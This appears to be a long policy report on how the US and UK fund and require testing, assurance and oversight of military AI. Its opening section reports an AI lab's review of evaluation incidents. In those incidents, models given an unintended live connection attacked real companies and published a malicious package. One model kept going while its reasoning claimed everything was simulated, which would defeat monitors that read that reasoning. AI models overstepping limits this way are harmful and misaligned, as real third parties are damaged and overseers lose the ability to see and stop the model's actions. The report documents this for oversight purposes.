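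Testing can itself cause damage if the facilities are badly set up. Before releasing its models, Anthropic has them attempt staged break-ins, in which a model must retrieve hidden information from another computer. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left the connection open.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July after a review of 141,006 test runs, describes three cases in which AI models affected real systems during tests. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. A second, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. A third broke into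 an unrelated firm's application, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in test records that its first search had missed.

Anthropic thinks that checking every internet connection before the tests, or watching the logs live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Neither measure is expensive for a large AI company, so lack of money is a poor explanation for their absence. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but that work did not cover tests run by outside firms. Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration itself.

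In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. It changed its view in September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original record with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

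Tests before release had not predicted the Mythos 5 incident because none had combined mixed signs of whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution, so running them more times would have added little. One kind of monitor would have missed the incident even afterwards, because it relied on the model's written reasoning, in which the model claimed that everything was simulated. Monitors that blocked actions as they happened did better.

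Anthropic is describing its own failures here, but the September revision makes the company look worse, which is a reason to believe it. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, agreed to investigate. Anthropic found no single cause for the model's biased reasoning.

None of these were military tests, and the models ran without the protections that customers get. But armed forces that test agents will face the same problem with higher stakes. If an agent in a practice command post has a live connection to a real unit, it could send that unit an order that everyone in the room believes is part of the exercise. Testers need an isolated network, someone to verify the isolation before each run, and a way to halt the agent. This is a reason to fund test facilities as well as testers, provided that some of the money pays for people to check the facilities.

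### The failures nobody hears about

These cases can show how a failure happens, but not how often failures happen. The Minab strike does not establish that Maven's error rate is one in 13,000, because nobody has published a review of the other strikes. The strike on the school became known because it killed so many children in a city. If the same outdated record had led to a missile strike on an empty warehouse, there might have been no news coverage or inquiry.

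Prevented failures are even harder to find. If an analyst had seen the 2019 note and removed the school from the list, no newspaper would have reported the strike that didn't happen. Classified programmes can hide both their disasters and their successful checks. An invented comparison shows how badly this can mislead:

| | Open programme, much testing | Secret programme, little testing |
|---|---|---|
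| Serious faults at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Faults found in trials | 90 | 20 |
| Faults left for troops to discover | 10 | 80 |
| Share of trial failures that journalists learn about | 20% | 5% |
| Share of field failures that journalists learn about | 50% | 5% |
| Failures the public reads about | 23 | 5 |

The open programme looks almost five times worse, although its troops encounter only an eighth as many faults. Anduril therefore has a point when it complains about stories based on a handful of crashes. The same objection applies to the Pentagon's success stories, since officials also choose which results to publish.

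An armed force could estimate how often it misidentifies targets by reviewing a random sample of strikes, including those nobody complained about. If reviewers examined 300 of the 13,000 strikes and found no misidentified targets, the error rate would probably be below 1%, which could still mean up to 130 wrong targets. At 40 hours per strike, the review would occupy about six analysts for a year and cost about $1.6 million. The strikes could stay classified, because the public would need only the error rate and the method used to estimate it.

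## How other governments and civilian AI institutes fund this work

The Pentagon's budget has large, visible sums for military AI but only scattered ones for checking it. The cause could be American politics, including Hegseth's impatience with test requirements, or the way any defence ministry keeps its accounts. Britain is a useful comparison because its Ministry of Defence is officially more favourable to safeguards. In its rulebook for military AI, the ministry rejects the idea that ethics is a barrier to innovation.

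### British spending plans

The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026) covers £298 billion over the four financial years from April 2026 to March 2030. Its spending on new technology includes about £3.6 billion for AI and autonomy, with £380 million in the first year and £1.3 billion in the last. Their share of the whole defence budget would rise from 0.6% to 1.6%.

The plan's chapter on AI names projects that account for only £300 million of this spending. Taskforce RAID, which reports directly to the head of the armed forces, gets £100 million to supply soldiers with AI in sprints of six to nine months. Another £100 million goes to decision-support software from Project FRONTIER and to related work. The remaining £100 million is for Army command software and for sorting underwater surveillance data. In August 2026 the Ministry of Defence (2026) told Parliament that £7.2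 million of the £200 million for the first two items was for existing commitments, so most of that money was still only planned.

The chapter gives no sum for assurance. It promises policy frameworks for dependable and responsible AI, and elsewhere the plan announces an online marketplace to help people find test facilities, but the plan gives no cost for either. Some testing money is part of weapons spending, as in the United States. The plan includes more than £5 billion for autonomous systems, which also pays for a drone-testing centre in Swindon, according to the UK government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen armed forces*.

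The ministry's plan ring-fences £500 million for changes that save money later, such as modern computer systems, because the ministry has tended to put off such work in favour of more immediate needs. Programme managers have the same reason to put off testing, but the plan's AI chapter includes no similar fund for it.

Even the total for AI is uncertain. In February 2024 James Cartlidge, then a defence minister, told Parliament that the ministry's overall AI spending was difficult to calculate because the costs were usually part of wider programmes. The ministry was following more than 250 AI projects at the time and had more than 400 by April 2025 (Ministry of Defence, 2025), although the two counts may use different definitions.

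Counting contracts is a worse method. The Ministry of Defence (2026) reported in January that it had awarded two AI contracts since July 2024, but that many others included AI without being labelled as AI contracts. For example, if the British Army bought a drone with a recognition program, the contract might well be labelled only as a drone purchase.

### What the British rules require

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to every defence project that includes AI. It separates what teams "must" do from what they "should" do. For a British version of the Army's drone, the team must:

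- assess the ethical risks at the outset, and again if the project changes materially;
- keep separate sets of pictures for training, for the developers' tests and for independent verification;
- test the program at the edges of its intended conditions, and show that it behaves safely outside them;
- check both old and new behaviour after an update;
- monitor the drone's performance in service, and withdraw it if it behaves unacceptably.

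These duties are much firmer than the American tenets, which are based on a memo, though the Pentagon also has a binding manual for operational tests. The British directive also forbids AI where the evidence about its safety is too uncertain, which could rule out some agents in command posts. Where AI replaces a person, the team may be able to argue that it is no riskier than the person was. Khlaaf and Myers West reject that comparison, but it gives the team a standard it can test against.

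Each use of AI gets one of five risk ratings, from minor to critical. The organisation running the project can itself approve uses with the two lowest ratings. Uses rated critical go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to a minister.

A weakness of the rating is that it is based on the risk that remains if all the precautions work as intended. If the team assumes that soldiers will catch nearly all the drone's mistakes, but tired soldiers catch only half, someone too junior may have approved the project. The directive singles out AI used in weapons for special attention, but the level of risk still determines whether such a project goes to the ministry's central AI policy unit.

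To oversee these duties, the directive requires each main defence organisation to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Large or ethically risky projects should also have an ethics manager, who may hold another job, and some independent check. But the directive provides no money for the roles or the tests. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished, and lets teams that fall short plan how they will comply. That is sensible for a new rulebook, since teams can't use tools that don't exist yet, but a team without money for tests could take years to comply.

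The Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel brings in experts from universities, industry and campaign groups. The *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024) record the warning that "Responsible AI is not free". They also record that budgets need to include training, skills and technical assurance.

### Who does the checking in Britain

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the directive's first year. Seventeen organisations, from the Royal Navy to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, each named a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers must make sure their organisation has proper checks and submits a yearly statement backed by evidence. They are senior managers and do not test or certify systems themselves.

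Some of them rely on technical experts who help alongside their main jobs. This worked for selected projects, but in their statements the officers stressed the value of dedicated teams, particularly in larger organisations. They all said the biggest challenge was the shortage of qualified and experienced staff. The report says that growing safely will take "sustained investment" but doesn't say how much.

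It also says that each organisation's governance is proportionate to its use of AI. The officers were describing their own organisations, so this reassurance is weaker evidence than their complaints about staff.

Dedicated teams would be cheap. Three specialists at £100,000 each in each of the 17 organisations would cost £5.1 million a year, about 1.3% of the AI and autonomy money for 2026/27. This overstates the need, because some of the 17 hardly use AI. But the ministry would have to find 51 qualified people, and the officers complained that such people are scarce. Training might have to be funded along with the salaries.

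The British ethics panel met in February 2025 and not again until December, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). At the December meeting the panel asked to meet more often, and the ministry agreed to plan a regular schedule. The American working council on responsible AI also stopped meeting for part of 2025.

Besides urging caution, panel members wanted the updated policy to consider the ethical risks of not using AI, which is close to Hegseth's argument about delay. They also wanted soldiers to have real ways to disagree with a machine. One discussion raised the problem of small AI systems that never choose a target but influence the decisions leading up to that choice. A program that sorts surveillance reports could matter as much as the drone's recognition program but receive far less testing.

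Britain has made more visible progress on shared test equipment. Government Transformation's *MoD launches AI Model Arena to speed up defence procurement* describes a platform that can test up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The ministry's Defence AI Centre developed it with Advai, a British firm. The platform does much of what American agencies wanted when they asked industry for an evaluation harness in March 2026.

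But CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) finds that the arena is not permanently established, and recommends ring-fenced funding and secure facilities for classified work. It also finds no defined process for using the arena's results in monitoring after delivery. If the arena showed that a program struggled in fog, the people monitoring the drone in Estonia might never learn to watch for it.

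The need is growing because Britain is buying faster. Since April 2026 software and AI have had a three-month route to a contract, whereas contracts above £20 million used to take an average of 6.5 years. If the Army flew 50 trials a day for all three months and none failed, the roughly 4,500 trials would show a failure rate below about 1 in 1,500. That is good evidence for many purposes but well short of the strictest safety level. Testing could continue after the contract is signed if the contract gives the ministry access to the model and its data. CSIS points out that the ministry's standard terms were written for patents and technical drawings and do not properly cover training data or a model's internal numbers.

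One contract explicitly includes assurance. Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, lists £17.5 million of technical support for the Defence AI Centre from five firms, including Advai. The money also covers generative AI, battlefield applications and other work. Assurance would get £3.5 million if the five listed items shared the money equally, but nothing in the notice suggests that they do. Advai's two roles could also conflict if the firm helped to develop a model that the arena then tested.

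### The European Union, NATO and China

The European Defence Fund pays for joint research and development by companies and institutes from several EU countries. It awards money through calls for proposals, so a count of its spending on trustworthy or certifiable AI would start with the calls that name such work. That would give a minimum, since projects that build uncrewed vehicles also pay for their own tests.

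NATO's members pay for most of their own forces, so the alliance's main contribution may be common rules. JSP 936 says that NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is developing a certification standard for responsible AI. A shared standard could save far more than it costs to write. If ten allies buy the same drone and each spends £1 million on the same tests, they spend £10 million on results they could have got for £1 million.

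The saving depends on the allies trusting one another's results. Britain's directive requires the responsible officer to be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy, and an ally's certificate might not be enough. Conditions also differ, so a drone that an ally has tested in southern Spain may behave differently in Norwegian snow.

China publishes an annual defence total with too little detail to show what its armed forces spend on AI, let alone on testing it. Public tender notices can show that a Chinese unit wanted test equipment, but not how it used the equipment or whether a bad result ever stopped a weapon from going ahead. China's ruling party has reason to want predictable weapons because it insists on controlling the army, but it also has reason to hurry because the country is trying to overtake a rival. American officials who say that China will not wait for tests may be right,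 but they can't support the claim with a published budget.

### Civilian institutes

Some governments also pay civilian bodies to test advanced AI models. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), not the defence ministry. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change. Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

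The government planned £240 million for the institute in its 2025 spending review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Spread over three or four years, that is £60 million to £80 million a year. DSIT reports in its 2025/26 accounts that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 of the most advanced models. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is much smaller, with three people, though it doesn't test models itself.

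It is unclear how much of the institute's work serves the armed forces. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that it works with "the national security community". That could mean anything from giving advice to testing a particular model for an intelligence agency.

Defence ministries benefit even if the institute never works for them, because they buy many of the commercial models it tests. If the institute finds that a chatbot will help an attacker break into computers, an army thinking of connecting it to a military network would want to know. The institute also gives away Inspect, its testing software, which a ministry could use to test models on its own military tasks. A ministry still has to check each model for its own military use, because the institute's tests are general.

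A smaller British body researches how to measure and evaluate AI and helps companies that sell assurance. Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* records a four-year contract for this work worth £10.5 million before tax, or about £2.6 million a year. Several military safeguards lack good evaluation methods, so the research could be much more useful than its budget suggests.

The American counterpart to the AI Security Institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It is funded outside the defence budget. A count based only on defence accounts would therefore leave out any testing CAISI does for the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, which is one more reason to treat the American totals as incomplete.

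### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The usable figures are all British and all in pounds:

| Item | Period | Amount (£) | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and autonomy, Ministry of Defence | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | 3.6 billion | New technology, with any testing included | Planned |
| Autonomous systems, Ministry of Defence | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Over 5 billion | Drones, uncrewed vessels and a test centre | Planned |
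| Uncrewed systems, Ministry of Defence | Reported January 2026 | Over 450 million | Includes over 300 million for research and development | Spent |
| Taskforce RAID and Project FRONTIER | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | 200 million | Fast AI projects and decision software | Planned, with 7.2 million committed |
| Support for the Defence AI Centre | Dates not given | 17.5 million | Assurance together with other AI work | Contract awarded |
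| AI Security Institute | 2025 spending review | 240 million | Research on advanced models and tests of them | Planned |
| Centre for AI Measurement | April 2026 to March 2030 | 10.5 million | Measurement methods and help for industry | Contract signed |
| Assurance of military AI as a whole | – | No figure in the investment plan's AI chapter | – | – |

The figure for money already spent comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an answer to a member of Parliament. The table has no rows for the European Defence Fund, NATO, China or CAISI, so it compares sums only for Britain and the United States. A missing row does not mean that no figure exists or that nothing is spent.

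The rows overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. Much of the £3.6 billion for AI and autonomy is probably part of the £5 billion for autonomous systems. Some rows are promises that a later government could change, and others are signed contracts.

Dividing one row by another is just as risky. The AI Security Institute mostly checks commercial models for dangers to the public, while the £3.6 billion buys military technology. The institute's £240 million is about 7% of that sum, but the real share for military safeguards could be higher or lower.

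Comparing countries is also difficult because they may record the same spending differently. Suppose two countries each spend £95 million building a drone and £5 million testing it. If the first pays for the tests from the drone's budget and the second gives the £5 million to a national test centre, the first appears to spend nothing on testing, even though the drones are equally well tested.

The British and US governments both publish large sums for military AI without a matching total for safeguards, so readers cannot tell from the figures which government checks its military AI more thoroughly.

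The evidence about staff is stronger because it doesn't depend on how anyone labels spending. The United States and Britain both have too few qualified people to support the offices responsible for safe AI. Hegseth's policies can't explain the British shortage, and Britain's firmer rules have not prevented it. A government that wants its rules followed also has to pay for staff to carry them out.

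Britain's defence ministry must report to Parliament each year on how it is carrying out the investment plan, starting by July 2027. It could use these reports to publish the missing figure for spending on AI assurance. Its accountants would first have to ask each programme what it spends on tests, which might be the most useful part of the work.

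## Rules that could make safeguards grow with capability

Neither the United States nor Britain has a rule that makes spending on safeguards rise when spending on military AI does. People who want more testing have to win the same argument every year, usually against an official who has a delivery date to meet. A standing rule would spare them that. American law already has such rules for small-business research, weapons tests and aircraft carriers, and Congress and the White House have recently proposed or ordered several for AI.

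### Laws in force and bills in progress

President Trump signed the defence authorisation act for FY2026 in December 2025. It requires the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E's legal duties, adopt a department-wide policy on AI security, develop a framework of security requirements for AI, and form a team to write a common method for assessing AI models. It also started a demonstration of near-real-time monitoring on weapons, mainly for cybersecurity. The Pentagon must now notify Congress if it waives its directive on autonomous weapons. None of these provisions ties funding for checking AI to funding for buying it.

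Congress had not finished the FY2027 act by early December. The most detailed AI provisions are in a House Armed Services subcommittee's text from May, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and a fast route for new commercial models. The full committee kept both when it approved the bill 44 to 12, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

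The bill the House passed on 22 July still included the incident programme, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A Senate committee had approved a separate bill in June, but a vote to open debate on it failed in July. Proposals often disappear while the leaders of the two committees negotiate a joint text. Those negotiations were still under way after Thanksgiving, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

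Trump's memorandum of 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), already requires all AI that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which is a demanding standard for a recognition program.

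Trump also told the Pentagon, acting through the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI. They have 120 days, until 3 October. Kane and Chaudhry therefore overstate the problem when they say the memorandum did not make any office responsible for assurance. They are right about funding, because a planned AI test range and research on reliability both depend on what Congress provides.

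### Spending floors

A spending floor reserves a minimum share of a budget for one purpose. In an October 2023 paper, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with 22 co-authors, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research money on safety and ethical use. *Science* published a version the following May. No major government or AI company appears to have adopted the one-third floor.

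OpenAI had made a smaller promise in July 2023, committing 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team studying how to control very capable AI. The promise was voluntary, so managers could abandon it, and the company dissolved the team in May 2024. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received that much computing power.

Floors set by law have done better. Since 1982 Congress has made large federal agencies reserve a share of their outside research money for small businesses, in recent years 3.2%. The money reaches small firms, but the programme's legal authority lapsed from October 2025 to April 2026. Guaranteed money also attracts people who are good at claiming it. At a hearing in May, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), Michael explained that the Pentagon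 now caps how many proposals a firm may submit on each topic, partly to reduce abuse.

What a floor would provide for autonomous weapons depends mostly on the budget it applies to:

| Budget | Size ($m) | 1% floor ($m) | One-third floor ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole DAWG request, FY2027 | 54,600 | 546 | 18,200 |
| "Collaborative autonomy" within it | 4,500 | 45 | 1,500 |
| DAWG if the Senate's $3 billion comes on top of the discretionary request | 4,000 | 40 | 1,333 |
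| Discretionary request only | 1,000 | 10 | 333 |

One per cent of the whole DAWG request is nearly five times what the Pentagon wants for DOT&E's account. Bengio and Hinton asked for a third of research money. That share fits the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy, where it would be $1.5 billion, better than the whole request, which is mostly for buying drones, defences and containers. A third of the whole request would be more than three times all the visible testing money for every kind of weapon.

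The larger budgets may never exist, because the White House is not considering reconciliation next year either, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. If Congress approved only the discretionary request, a 1% floor would provide $10 million. The floor should shrink along with the weapons money, but testers hired when budgets were larger might then lose their jobs.

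Testers could spend $546 million a year if most of it paid for trials. At $2,000 each, that would pay for 273,000 trials, enough for about 22 teams to fly 50 a day each. If the same sum went to specialists at $250,000 each, nearly 2,200 would have to be found, and the Responsible AI Division has three. A third of the DAWG request would pay for about 73,000 specialists. A sensible spending floor would therefore start low and rise over several years as testers finish their training.

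The easiest way to get around a spending floor is to relabel existing spending. The DAWG request includes $4.3 billion for personnel, exercises and upkeep. By calling an eighth of that "operational evaluation", officials could meet a 1% floor without testing anything new. This need not be dishonest, because soldiers do learn about a drone's faults in exercises. Such changes can happen innocently. Dave Tremper, a Navy research official, told the May hearing that part of a fall in the service's science budget came from moving work to a spending code where it fitted better.

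A percentage also ties safeguard funding to the size of the purchase rather than to the amount of testing needed. If the Army buys 1,000 drones at $20,000 each, 1% is $200,000, which pays for 100 trials. If it buys 100,000 of the same drone, 1% is $20 million, which pays for 10,000 trials, even though the drones run the same program and finding its faults takes the same work.

The larger fleet should get more testing because a shared fault would do more damage, but it doesn't need a hundred times more testing. In the earlier example, each $2 million round of testing halved the chance of failure, and three rounds were best for everyone when a failure did $100 million of damage. If the damage were a hundred times greater, nine rounds would be best, so spending on tests should triple. A rule based on the number of different systems, how often they are updated and the harm a failure could do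 would fit better than a flat share, though it would be harder to write into law.

### Protected budget lines and published totals

Congress can also give a safeguard its own line in the budget. The law on DOT&E requires the President to list the office's funding separately, so anyone can see the proposed cut of two-thirds, though the separate line did not prevent it.

The FY2026 act tried to prevent it by requiring "enough" money in each request, but department officials decide what is enough and face no penalty if they are wrong. The House subcommittee's text has a stronger version for early research. Each armed service would send its research budget to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who would certify whether it was adequate. The Secretary would then have to tell Congress which budgets were inadequate and what the department proposed to do about them.

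A similar rule already covers test ranges, whose budgets the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center certifies. Congress could extend it to the testing money inside AI programmes. The main risk is choosing a certifier who is also responsible for delivering the technology. Michael, the current under secretary, told the Senate that his job is to deliver technology "at velocity and scale" and that the Test Resource Management Center is now under his leadership, along with the CDAO and DARPA. DOT&E's director would be a safer choice because that office isn't responsible for delivery.

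The certifier would also have to make hard judgements. Chris Manning, who oversees the Army's research, told the hearing that the service had accepted risk in its autonomy research and planned to rely on commercial investment. That helps explain why the Army's early research budget lines with AI in their names have no money in the FY2027 request. Relying on commercial investment may work for navigation software, but not for defences against enemy camouflage, which have few buyers.

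Publishing total spending on safeguards would require less political will. Every programme would use common definitions to report its planned and actual spending on testing, red-teaming, monitoring and oversight staff, and the department would publish the total. Classified programmes could contribute a single combined figure. No programme would have to spend more, so officials would have less reason to relabel other spending as safeguards, at least until Congress began to judge them by the total.

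Another House proposal makes such reporting more urgent. It would let the Pentagon use research, procurement or operations money at any stage of a program's life, including testing. The manager of the Army's drone could then pay for monitoring from whichever account still had money. But the account would no longer help outsiders tell what the money was for, and they have few other clues.

### Conditions on fielding

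Rules about fielding make the check a condition of using the weapon rather than setting the budget, so a programme has to find the money for the test before it can go ahead. The best-established American rule bars major weapons from going beyond low-rate production, the first limited batches, until operational testing is complete. The director of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, must approve the projected funding along with the test plan.

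The law requires a weapon to be tested but does not require it to pass. It also allows a lot of "low-rate" production. Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 F-35 fighters by the time the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. The company later had to modify many of them, which costs more than building them correctly at the start.

Software makes this condition even weaker. Stopping production makes sense when a missile has a bad wiring harness, because each new missile would repeat the fault. But an updated recognition program can reach 10,000 drones overnight, long after the airframe has met the law's condition, so a condition for AI has to apply to the update.

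Directive 3000.09 comes closer to making safeguards grow with capability. Two under secretaries and the country's second-highest military officer carry out the two reviews it requires, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews in urgent cases. The 2023 version also requires realistic testing, and new tests if machine learning changes how a weapon operates.

Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican who chairs the subcommittee on emerging threats, raised the directive with Michael at the May hearing. She said that DAWG's budget was growing enormously and that the department was joining AI targeting to autonomous munitions at a pace not contemplated when the directive was written. She asked if the department had formally reviewed whether its rules were keeping up.

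Michael did not say that it had, but he agreed that the directive needed updating and said the policy office would lead the work. He argued that the rules should recognise different levels of risk and change more often. He gave the example of an interceptor in space that would have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch. Nobody can study each target in that time, so people have to exercise almost all their judgement beforehand, by deciding when the weapon may fire and testing whether it stays within those limits. Faster weapons therefore make the review before fielding more important.

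Ernst supports DAWG's expansion but was concerned that policy needs to grow with it. Senator Elissa Slotkin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, went further and said Congress should set the limits itself. She has introduced a bill that would keep a human involved in decisions about life and death and about launching nuclear weapons.

Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered yearly reviews after that. The new version was not yet public in late September, according to *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, an article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo based on Washington Post reporting. The same article cites anonymous participants in United Nations talks in Geneva that month, who said American and Russian diplomats had removed passages that would have required AI weapons to work predictably and people to review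 targets chosen by AI. If they are right, the updated directive may be looser than the 2023 version, which has similar requirements, but a country can oppose an international rule and still keep a similar one at home.

The House text would give the Pentagon a year to revise the directive and related policies, and would extend the rules to software that recommends targets or otherwise influences the use of force. Maven would then need approval, testing and auditable records in proportion to the risk. This would close the gap Representative Jacobs pointed out. The department would report twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended.

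Whether such a rule works will depend partly on definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions, at a time when people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. A drone that selects a tank and gives a soldier two seconds to object might or might not count as one. If one classification requires months of review, designers will try to avoid it.

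The strictest condition in the House text applies to quantum computers, not AI. The Pentagon could not develop or acquire one until someone had validated and verified it under a new policy. The Secretary could waive this for a particular machine, but would have to justify the waiver to Congress within 15 days. Such a rule is easier to apply to quantum computers because the department will buy few of them and DARPA already has a programme for judging them. There is no comparable test yet for AI agents in command posts, so the same rule would effectively ban them until testing methods improve.

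Waivers can undo any of these conditions. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the Department of Homeland Security recently let its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, including prohibitions on particular uses, if the exception is lawful and the reasons are on file. Armed forces need some way to make exceptions in a war. The quantum proposal is a better model because the Secretary has to sign each exception and Congress hears about it within days.

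### Money held back until a test is done

Congress can forbid a department to spend part of its money until the department delivers something. The FY2026 act held back a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over unedited videos of strikes on alleged drug boats and some overdue reports. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate's new bill also contains many travel restrictions on officials who have not met set objectives. Congress attached no such penalty to the report it wanted on DOT&E's reorganisation, and that report was months late.

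Withholding travel money is a mild penalty that affects an official but doesn't delay any weapon. Withholding money from the weapon itself would do more to change a manager's incentives. If Congress gave DAWG $4 billion but held back a quarter until DOT&E had approved a test plan for each system, the programme would need approved plans to get the remaining $1 billion. Its managers would then have a financial reason to plan tests, which otherwise only use up their budget.

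If the condition is only that a report arrives, even a thin report will release the money. DOT&E had regained only some of its lost posts by January 2026, so it could become a bottleneck, and troops would wait because of a staff shortage that the programme did not cause. Congress usually makes research money available for only two years, so a long delay could waste it. Legislators know these risks and rarely hold back large sums from a weapon they want.

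The method suits a single, checkable event, such as completing a field trial and giving the committees the results, but it works poorly for monitoring, which has no end point.

### Staffing and independence in law

The law already requires that DOT&E's director have "sufficient professional staff", yet Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilian posts without any change to the law. The department's leaders decide how many staff are "sufficient", just as they decide how much money is "enough".

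Numerical requirements are harder to dispute. Congress requires the Navy to have at least 11 operational aircraft carriers, and when the Navy expected to fall to ten for a few years after the *Enterprise* retired, the Pentagon had to ask Congress for an exception. A minimum of, say, 80 posts at DOT&E would have forced Hegseth to ask for one too. But the minimum would stay at 80 even if the number of AI systems doubled.

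If the law set a minimum ratio of testing posts to weapons programmes, the number of posts required would grow with the number of programmes. Before the cut, DOT&E's air, naval, space and land teams had about one post for every four programmes. Applied to the 173 programmes on the shorter list, that ratio would give them 43 posts, 15 more than they had in January 2026. At $250,000 each, the additional posts would cost under $4 million a year. Officials could still get around the ratio by taking programmes off the list or leaving posts vacant, so the law would have to count only filled posts and require an explanation for each removal.

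Testers' independence needs as much attention as their numbers, and plans for autonomous weapons may reduce that independence. On 30 September Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is supposed to produce a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the project's lead office would handle both technology development and developmental testing, while a joint task force would handle operational testing as well as training and deployment. The Senate committee's bill would authorise a similar command with its own budget line and operational test authority.

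There is a good argument for this, since a command that will use the drones in battle wants drones that work and would test them with its own soldiers. The armed services also have test agencies, which Congress left in place when it created DOT&E. But the task force would be judging the systems it was about to deploy, under leaders whose success depends on deploying them quickly. If Congress authorises the command, it could limit that conflict of interest by stating that DOT&E still approves the test plans and reports on the results, whatever the drones cost.

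That may not arise this year. Support for the command in the final act looked doubtful in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The President can set up a command without a new law, but its special powers over budgets and purchasing may need one.

### Contract terms that let testers in

Testers can examine only what the contract lets them see. For the drone's recognition program, the Army would want a fixed copy of each version, notice before every update, a description of the training pictures, logs from the field, and permission to share results with other parts of the government. These terms cost little if the Army asks for them while several firms are competing. Once it has bought 10,000 drones from one firm, that firm can charge far more for the same terms.

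The June memorandum requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can switch off an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps with updates because a tester could repeat the tests when a company seeks that approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's requirements to become contract terms (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

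But the White House wrote this clause to protect the government's use of AI, and it doesn't address a tester's right to inspect a model or its data. The clause could even remove a valuable safeguard, such as a quick way to shut down a model's newest version if the vendor discovers that it mistakes ambulances for troop carriers. Contracts could allow for a quick shutdown by requiring the vendor to report the fault at once and a named officer to answer within hours.

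Vendors' own limits on use are a different kind of check, and the Pentagon has mostly rejected them. Michael told the Senate that seven of eight AI companies had accepted "all lawful use". He said the contract terms of the eighth, Anthropic, ruled out battlefield management, weapons development, directing interceptors and targeting an enemy's military infrastructure. That list is much longer than the two uses Anthropic is known to have refused, which are fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance.

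Outsiders can't settle the difference because the terms are confidential. When Senator Gary Peters asked to read them, Michael said non-disclosure agreements were an obstacle but promised to try to get him access. If a member of the committee that oversees the Pentagon can't readily see what an AI contract allows, a tester several levels down in the department may not be able to either. Congress could require vendors to let its committees and the department's testers read all such terms.

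The Pentagon demands access when it sees a risk to its own networks. Under rules that took effect on 8 September, it can buy AI coding services only if the vendor allows designated officials to audit and monitor their use. Software teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to write or test a program. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes these terms, which would be nearly as useful for a targeting program as for a coding assistant.

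Field reports that both FY2027 bills would add right-to-repair rules and make "government purpose rights" the default. These rights generally let the government use a contractor's technical data for its own purposes. The Senate's version is narrower and doesn't settle how the rights would apply to subcontractors, who may well have built the recognition program. Lawmakers designed these rights for repair manuals, so they may also not cover a model's internal numbers.

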